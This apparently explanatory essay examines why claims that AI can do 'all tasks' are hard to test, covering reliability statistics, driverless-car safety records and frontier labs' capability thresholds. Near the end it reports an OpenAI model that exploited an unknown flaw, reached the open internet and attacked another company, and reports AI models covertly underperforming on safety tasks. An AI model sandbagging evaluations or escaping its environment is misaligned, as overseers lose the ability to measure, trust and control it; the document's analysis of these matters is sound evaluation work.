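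A mixed claim becomes refutable if its author specifies where to look. Watkins contrasts "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", which gives no directions for finding one, with "Everybody has a mother", where "mother" means the person one was joined to by an umbilical cord. In principle, one could trace a person's life back to its beginning and find no such mother. Similarly, he argues that three years of failed research do not refute the belief that a disease has a cure, but do refute the belief that three years of hard research would find it.

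A developer could state an endpoint with limits on time and money, such as "For every task, our engineers can get the system to succeed within two weeks and for less than $50,000." A single task on which they ran out of time or money would refute this claim. Testing could not confirm it, because it still covers every task. Its truth would also depend partly on how good the engineers were.

### No free lunch

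The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical counterpart to the lack of a theory linking tested and untested tasks. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version for optimisation methods in 1997, but Majumdar relies on the version for learning. If we give equal weight to every pattern the data could follow, all learning methods have the same average error on unseen cases, so a method that does better than average on some patterns must do worse on others. Majumdar infers that describing a system as a general learner requires stating or assuming something about the tasks it will meet.

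The reasoning also applies to testers, who are trying to learn which tasks a system can do. Suppose the system has passed 1,000 tests and ten tasks remain. The results so far are consistent with all 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure on those ten tasks. If all the patterns are equally likely, the system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, the same as if it had failed most of the first 1,000 tests.

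That conclusion is absurd, and it results from the equal weighting, which treats each untested task as an independent coin toss. Real tasks have much in common. Many require reading instructions, for instance, so a system that has passed 1,000 varied tests will probably do well on ten more of the same kind.

The theorems show that any prediction about untested tasks depends on an assumption about how those tasks resemble the tested ones. This assumption is easy to defend for another ten programming problems, but much harder to defend for every task there is. The theorems don't show that benchmark scores are worthless, or that no machine could do everything people can do.

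### Tasks that no program can do

If the class of tasks is unrestricted, a proof can refute a mixed claim, even though testing cannot. The class then includes the halting problem, and no program can always tell whether another program will stop.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D runs on its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist. Better prompts and harnesses won't help, because a computer system with a new harness is still a program.

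This proof applies only when a correct answer is required for every program, with no limit on how long the program may run. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour, for example, by running it for an hour.

### A measure that covers every environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence with an extremely wide but exactly defined domain. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer is limited:

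Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which is the system under assessment, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, as a maze or a game of chess might.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
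- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight.

The formula avoids the logical problem of "all" by replacing it with a weighted sum. An agent can fail completely in countless environments and still score well, so one failure doesn't refute the claim that it has a high score. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is defined to have the highest possible score.

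Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, including any that are still running and might yet produce the right result. Researchers can estimate the score by sampling environments with short programs, but they cannot always tell how close the estimate is.

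The weights are at least as big a drawback for anyone interested in "every task". A program that simulated a hospital ward in detail would be extremely long, so nursing would add almost nothing to the score, while tiny abstract puzzles would add a lot. The weights also depend on which programming language is used to measure length, and the formula doesn't specify one. Legg and Hutter gave generality an exact definition, but an employer couldn't tell from a high score whether a system could do the employer's work.

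### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar drops the requirement of success on every task. He writes a claim of AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is a distribution specifying how likely each task is to come up, Π is a way of scoring performance, and B is a budget for resources such as computation and time. He argues that a claim of AGI has to specify all of these.

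He then lists nine conditions that an AGI must satisfy. The one closest to "all tasks" is breadth:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ

Here θ is the passing score and δ is the allowed failure rate. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system must score at least 0.8 on 95% of the tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. The other conditions require the system, among other things, to learn within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, handle combinations of tasks and estimate its own chances of success.

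Majumdar considers requiring a minimum score on every task but rejects the idea, because a single task added to make the system fail would then determine its rating. He also proves that, for a finite family of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions of those tasks equals its lowest score on any one task. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0.1 on the hundredth. Its average is 0.892 if the tasks are equally common, but 0.1 for a user who needs only the hundredth task. Guaranteeing a good average for every mix of tasks therefore requires a good score on every task.

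From this he concludes that no definition of AGI based on expected performance can be independent of the distribution. This goes further than the proof, because a system could score well on all 100 tasks and would then do well under every distribution over them.

Majumdar calls a set of tasks a "cliff set" if the system falls below the passing score on all of them and a very small change in the task distribution can introduce them. He shows why this matters by moving a little probability from the original distribution to one task the system fails. If that task becomes common enough, the system no longer meets the breadth condition, even though the system has not changed.

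He describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", but his own theorem requires it to be larger than the allowed failure rate. Existing failures count toward that rate, so if the definition allows 5% failures and the system currently fails 2% of the time, more than three percentage points of probability have to move to tasks that it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system is already at the limit. A shift of three points is still small, and a company could easily see one when it opens an office in a new country or takes on a different kind of customer.

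Two of his other theorems also prove less than he claims. One concerns robustness, meaning that performance should not drop much when somebody rewords or slightly alters the tasks. According to the theorem, a system fails this condition if any share of tasks above zero suffers a larger drop. But the condition allows some failures. If it allows 10% and only 1% of tasks suffer a larger drop, the system passes. The proof works only when the definition allows no failures, which makes the condition a requirement about all tasks again.

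The other theorem is meant to show that no finite set of observations can decide whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution. Majumdar compares a distribution on which the system satisfies the breadth condition with one that also contains a task it fails, and argues that testers cannot reliably tell them apart, but they often can. If the failing task comes up 10% of the time, the chance that 100 random draws all miss it is about 1 in 38,000.

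A corrected version would compare two distributions, one with a failure rate exactly at the allowed limit and one with a rate very slightly above it. No practical number of tests can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%. But this is the ordinary imprecision of measurement, and it matters only for borderline systems.

One of Majumdar's results limits the average gap between a system's score on the n tasks it was trained on and its score on new tasks from the same distribution. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the trained system contains about those n tasks. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar treats a small I as a reason to distrust evidence that skills transfer to new tasks, but by his own formula a smaller I lowers this limit. The result lets testers draw conclusions about untested tasks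 from the same distribution, but it doesn't cover any others.

### Certifying arbitrary programs and testing one system

Majumdar's most ambitious argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can take any program's code and always correctly determine whether that program has the property.

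The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program plays perfect noughts and crosses. For any program P, a programmer could write a program Q that first runs P and then plays perfect noughts and crosses. Q plays perfectly if P stops, but never makes a move if P runs for ever. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, and since no program can work that out for every P, the checker cannot exist.

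Majumdar defines AGI only by a system's behaviour. He argues that if some systems qualify and others don't, Rice's theorem applies, so no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, including one that the AGI runs on itself. He therefore calls plans for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "ill-posed" if they rely on such self-certification.

Majumdar's own definition weakens this argument because it gives every system a budget. Suppose the budget is an hour for each task. The checker then doesn't need to know whether P would ever stop. It can run Q for an hour, and if Q has not made a move by then, Q has failed. Majumdar treats a system that exceeds its budget as if it ran for ever, but a checker can use a clock to distinguish the two. With a finite list of tasks, fixed limits and exact scoring rules, somebody could in principle run the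 system on every task and record the results. This might take far too long in practice, but Rice's theorem would not rule it out.

Even without a budget, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. An evaluator usually has one system to assess and can answer "I don't know". Programmers regularly prove things about particular programs, often by writing those programs to make the proof easier.

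Rice's theorem also does not rule out statistical evidence. A team can test a system on 1,000 randomly drawn tasks and estimate, with some chance of error, how often it succeeds under those conditions. An AI system that builds its own successor could test it the same way, without having to prove that the successor is an AGI. Like a human tester, it would still have to make assumptions about tasks outside the distribution it sampled from.

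## How much a finite number of tests can show

Even when testers cannot prove that a system does every task, a few hundred tests can support the weaker claim that its failure rate is below a given limit. The limit applies to a stated distribution of tasks, such as the requests that one company's help desk receives, and the claim has a stated chance of being wrong.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails a share p of the tasks in a distribution, and testers draw n tasks at random from that distribution. The system passes each task with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 5% of tasks will pass ten in a row about 60% of the time, but 100 in a row only about once in 170 attempts.

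A long run of successes therefore makes a high failure rate implausible. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

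p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system passes 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

One failure disproves a claim about all tasks, but it does not rule out a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. To support that claim, testers need 473 tasks if they see one failure, instead of about 300 if they see none.

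The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a perfect run of 300 tasks would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they started, so it need not be 95%.

### From 99% to "all"

A system that succeeds 99% of the time on each of 1,000 independent tasks will fail about ten of them on average. The probability that it passes all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To have a 95% chance of passing all 1,000, it would need a failure rate of about 0.005% on each task. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take more than 58,000 tests without a failure.

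The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often happen together. If a system's only weakness is that it loses its internet connection on 1% of days, it has a 99% chance of success on each task, but on 99 days out of 100 it passes all 1,000. Most systems probably fall between the extremes of fully independent failures and failures that all happen together.

Testers might still want to know how probable it is that the system never fails. Carnap was not sure that such a number exists. Testers can calculate one, but only if they first assume how likely each failure rate was before testing. Suppose they have just watched a system pass 300 tasks from an endless supply:

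- If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the probability that the system never fails is still zero, and no number of further successes will raise it.
- If they gave a 10% chance to the system never failing, and spread the other 90% evenly over all failure rates, the probability is now 97%.
- If they gave the same 10% chance to the system never failing, but otherwise expected it to fail one task in 1,000, the probability is now only 13%. A system with that failure rate would pass 300 tasks about 74% of the time anyway.

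The test results are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the assumptions. The last assumption is probably the most realistic for a strong system, because any remaining weaknesses are likely to be rare.

### The right tasks and the same system

The rule of three works only if testers sample from the distribution of tasks that the system will be used for, and if the system in use is the one they tested. Both assumptions often fail.

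Suppose one request in 1,000 at a help desk is in Welsh, and the system fails all of these. A random sample of 300 requests will contain no Welsh about 74% of the time, so the testers will probably report a perfect score. Their 1% bound is correct for that help desk. But if the company opens an office in Wales, where 20% of requests are in Welsh, the system will fail at least 20% of the requests there.

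Littlewood and Strigini give the same warning about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They observe that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They add that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was.

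Littlewood and Strigini also explain that changing a system is a problem because repairing one fault may introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

Strictly, then, the count of successful tests should go back to zero after every update. If a developer updates a model every month and testers can run 100 tasks a day, they can run only about 3,000 tasks per version, so they can't get a bound on the failure rate below about 0.1%. They can combine results from several versions only by assuming that the newest version is at least as good as the older ones.

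### Averages and worst cases

A bound on the failure rate describes an average. A pharmacy's system might handle 99.9% of prescriptions correctly and fail every time a doctor prescribes two particular drugs together. That average may satisfy the pharmacy, but a patient who takes both drugs needs to know about the worst case, and so does anyone who expects an attack, because an attacker who finds the combination can submit it every time.

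Mechanical engineers often get evidence about worst cases by overloading things. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 40, so one severe test covers many milder ones. Littlewood and Strigini object that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails because of specific, unobvious combinations of events, and seldom because of too much of one identifiable stress. For example, a program that handles a spreadsheet of a million rows can still crash on 29 February.

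The remaining options are to search for failures or to prove that there are none. The rule of three can't give a failure rate for a search that finds nothing, because people who look for failures do not choose tasks at random. A proof can cover every input, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world.

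### When the required failure rate is tiny

Littlewood and Strigini focused mainly on software whose failure could kill people. The requirement they say is quoted most often is that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

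They then ask what an observer with almost no prior opinion could conclude from a perfect test. If the software has run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to be equally confident of a billion more. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can be 50% confident of a million hours without a failure only if they were already nearly that confident before the test began.

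Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as software improves, because the faults that show up most often are found and repaired first. In one set of test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. The estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units.

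Littlewood and Strigini considered several ways around the problem:

- A developer could point to a good record. But if ten out of ten earlier projects met the requirement, and the observer had no other information, the chance that the next one will is only 11/12, or about 92%.
- Several teams could write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. This does improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others.
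- The developer could combine different kinds of evidence. This justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, though not dramatically more.

Littlewood and Strigini did not deny that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from operating many copies of the switches. The question was how to know that a new system was this reliable before putting it into use, and they concluded that there was no way to do so for complex software at the time.

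Most AI capability endpoints don't require anything close to the airliner standard of one failure in a billion hours. An office assistant that makes a mistake once a week may be acceptable. But "all tasks", taken literally, is stricter than the airliner standard because it allows no failures.

### Better than every human

The top level of the Levels of AGI requires a system to outperform all humans. Testers can only compare the system with the best score in a sample of people, and Burnell and colleagues noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

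If 1% of adults could beat the best score in a random sample of 300 adults, the chance that the sample missed all of them is about 5%. By the statistical rule of three, testers can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of adults would beat that score. In a country with 50 million adults, that could still be almost 500,000 people.

The sample also shows little about how much better those people are. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people will typically be a little over three standard deviations above the average, and the best of five billion will be more than six above it. But few skills are certain to follow a bell curve that far out, and a sample of 1,000 contains too few exceptional people to check. A percentile such as the 90th is much easier to estimate, because about 100 people in the sample will score above it. The estimate will usually fall between the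 true 88th and 92nd percentiles.

Luck causes an error in the other direction. The top scorer was probably both able and lucky, and might do worse on a second attempt. Testing more people also tends to raise the top score, so the same system could outperform "all humans" in a sample of 300 but not in a sample of 3,000.

### "All conditions" on the road

Engineers have already faced an endpoint of this kind in driving automation. SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts such automation into levels from 0 to 5.

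At Level 4, the system does all the driving and can bring the car to a safe stop without human help, but only within its operational design domain. This is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as certain road types, areas, speeds, weather and lighting. An airport shuttle on a fenced track and a taxi in city traffic can both be Level 4, so the level means little unless the manufacturer also states the domain.

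A Level 5 system does the same things without a limited domain. The standard calls this "unconditional" but qualifies the term. The system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, on any road and in any conditions that a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably manage in an ordinary vehicle. It can still be Level 5 if it pulls over and waits during a white-out snowstorm or a flood, or if it stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons. SAE International concedes that the requirement might be impossible to meet if read literally.

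Even with these limits, Level 5 covers every passable road in a region, in every season. According to SAE International, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would verify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. If a Level 5 system comes to a road it cannot drive, that disproves the claim that it can drive wherever a typical driver can, but it does not automatically drop the system to Level 4.

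### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If each mile is a test and a death is a failure, the rule of three gives:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

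The cars would have to cover that distance without a death. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years, and engineers would surely change the software in that time. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

Testing for more common failures takes far less driving. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a fleet does at least as well. But real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't establish that driverless cars are safe, at least with respect to deaths and injuries. Their calculations were for full automation, so they compared the cars with drivers on all American roads. A service with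 a limited domain would need a different benchmark.

Strigini defended their conclusion in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list. Strigini noted that the argument assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that accident-free miles are the only evidence.

### What driverless taxis have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

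| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

For the most serious category, this works out to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

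The company made these calculations itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and independent researchers found a similar pattern. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The results varied from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, so an average over four cities can be a poor guide to any one of them.

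Some of the difference might come from empty cars, which have fewer people in them to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. This probably doesn't explain much, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

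The human benchmark for Waymo's crash figures includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The figures therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the current mix of drivers, but not that they are safer than a careful, sober driver, let alone every human. Waymo would like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

Waymo's total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company does not yet have enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock calculated their figure for one unchanging system with no deaths, using the national death rate, whereas Waymo's total combines many versions of its software in five urban areas. Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, so they could not have shown beforehand that the service was safe to launch. For decisions about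 new software, the company relies on other evidence, including simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

None of this is direct evidence about Level 5. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, classify the service as Level 4. The crash comparison covers only surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. With no miles driven in snow, the rule of three gives no bound on how often the cars would crash in it.

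A good test record may not extend beyond the conditions it covers. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company issued two recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). State officials said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The cars' good record on surface streets could still be entirely accurate, because it never included freeways.

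In a separate investigation, federal regulators are examining whether Waymo's 2025 software update fixed a fault that had let its cars drive past stopped school buses, according to Chen (2026), *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. That alone doesn't prove that the update failed, since the number of incidents also depends on how far the cars drove before and after it. Waymo's original recall filing reported no collisions, so these failures would not have shown up in its crash rates. A test result depends on what testers count as a failure, as well as on which tasks they include.

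### Writing down the domain

The claim that driverless cars can drive anywhere remains as hard to confirm as it was in 2016. Outsiders can check the narrower claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of five urban areas, because the company specified the roads, the kinds of crash and the drivers for comparison. Stating the domain also let California remove freeways from it without deciding whether Waymo's cars "can drive".

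A developer can still improve its record by quietly dropping the conditions in which its system does badly, unless it has to publish the domain before the tests and report every later change.

Claims about AGI are often too vague for anyone to tell which tasks to sample. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he did not specify a definition, a test or a threshold.

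## Safety thresholds and the problem of proving a capability absent

A company that wants to release a model usually has to show that the model is below its safety thresholds. If a threshold is set at serious help with building a biological weapon, the company has to defend the universal claim that no user could get such help from the model with any prompt, tool or further training.

It is much easier for a company to defend the claim that its model is below a safety threshold if the threshold includes the word "all". Suppose the threshold is the ability to do all the work of a laboratory's researchers. The model stays below it as long as it can't do one part of that work, and research has many parts. A developer could honestly report for years that a model was below this threshold, even if the model was already doing nine-tenths of the research.

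### What the companies' thresholds require

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Earlier versions tied dangerous capabilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards. ASL-3, for example, includes stronger protection against model theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company still uses the numbers for its current safeguards, but not to define what future models will need.

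Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains four thresholds:

- Known weapons: a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- New weapons: a well-resourced team could use a model for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.
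- Sabotage: people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

For now, Anthropic assesses automated research only in AI. It counts the threshold as met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress also counts if it is plausibly due to automated research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

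Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. The gains from two such years multiply to 81-fold, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023, and in May 2026 it said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well.

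Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no further precautions. The September 2025 version includes a level for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | Condition | Words that cover everything |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | None |
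| Anthropic, new weapons | Stands in for scarce specialists | "end-to-end" |
| Anthropic, AI research, by substitution | Could replace the company's research staff | "fully", "entire set" |
| Anthropic, AI research, by pace | Progress at twice the earlier rate | None |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Same effect as a skilled mid-career assistant for each researcher | "every" researcher |
| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | "fully automated" |
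| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | "all severity levels", "end-to-end" |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Could replace research teams at comparable cost | "fully", "any team" |

These words are hard to apply. "Any team" at Google probably means every team, but somebody could read it as only one, which would be a much lower bar.

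The phrase "all severity levels" in OpenAI's definition of Critical matters for a dispute that Fortune (2026) reported in July, over whether an OpenAI model had reached that threshold. The model had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. A single exploit cannot satisfy the part of the definition that covers every level of severity, although the incident might still count as a new kind of attack.

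### Arguing that a model cannot do something

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the term "inability argument" for a case that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The argument typically runs as follows:

1. The developer lists the ways in which somebody could use the model to cause the harm.
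2. For each one, it identifies a step that the attacker cannot avoid and could not complete without help.
3. It builds a test that is no harder than that step.
4. The model fails the test, although the testers tried hard to get it to succeed.
5. The developer concludes that the model could not provide the help.

A developer can make a universal claim manageable by identifying a step that every route to a harm requires, then testing whether the model can perform that step. This is sensible, but the argument fails if some route avoids the step, and the developer can't prove that its list of routes is complete.

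A test also fails to show that a capability is absent if the testers tried less hard than an attacker would. In October 2024, in its first review of its compliance with its own policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

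A better harness, the software around a model, can matter just as much. According to the system card Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4.6, a new harness more than doubled the model's performance on a test of making software run faster. Testers who had used only the standard harness would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

A model may also perform below its ability without saying so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). This makes failure at a task weaker evidence that the model can't do it.

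Developers can allow for such errors by leaving a margin. Anthropic's original policy called for tests that would trigger a warning while a model still had room for a sixfold increase in effective computation, which combines raw computation with better methods. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a model would use up that margin in about ten months, or about five at double the pace.

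Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be, and admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin. It also stopped requiring testers to use 1% of a model's computation on elicitation. Instead, they had to match the effort expected of real attackers and informally estimate how much further research would improve the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This is more honest than using a number that nobody could measure, but it gives outsiders less to check.

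Early-warning tests are another kind of margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that a model should reach the threshold before it could reach the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not, in the company's judgement, the critical level. Once every new model passes such a test, it no longer indicates how close any of them is to the critical level, and the developer needs harder tests.

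### Decisions made without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, but it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards first and continue the assessment afterwards.

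Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026 it took the same approach at the higher Critical level. After testing a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and consulting experts, it concluded that it could not rule out cybersecurity abilities at that level.

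A company that says "we cannot rule it out" is describing its evidence rather than the model. It can support that statement without demonstrating the dangerous ability, which is useful when a full demonstration would itself be dangerous. Taken strictly, though, the phrase applies to every model, because no set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. In practice, companies are less strict. Anthropic released Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but did not apply ASL-3 safeguards to Sonnet 4 because it was satisfied that this model was below the threshold. "Ruling out" therefore means reducing the doubt to a level the company finds acceptable, and none of the three companies gives that level as a number.

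### Can a model replace the people who build it?

Evidence about weapons comes partly from trials with human participants. For AI research, companies have relied much more on their own staff's opinions and on measures of how quickly their models are improving.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, a capability that was then one of its thresholds. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so that its precautions would not depend on those assessments alone.

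Part of the evidence was a staff survey. According to the system card, none of 16 employees thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the research staff, about one in six researchers could have thought it was possible.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. The absence of such reports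 is fairly good evidence when a model is widely used, because many people had a reason to try, but it would not help in assessing a model that a company used only internally.

Outside evaluators also began to run short of difficult tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success, and its results fitted the existing trend. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

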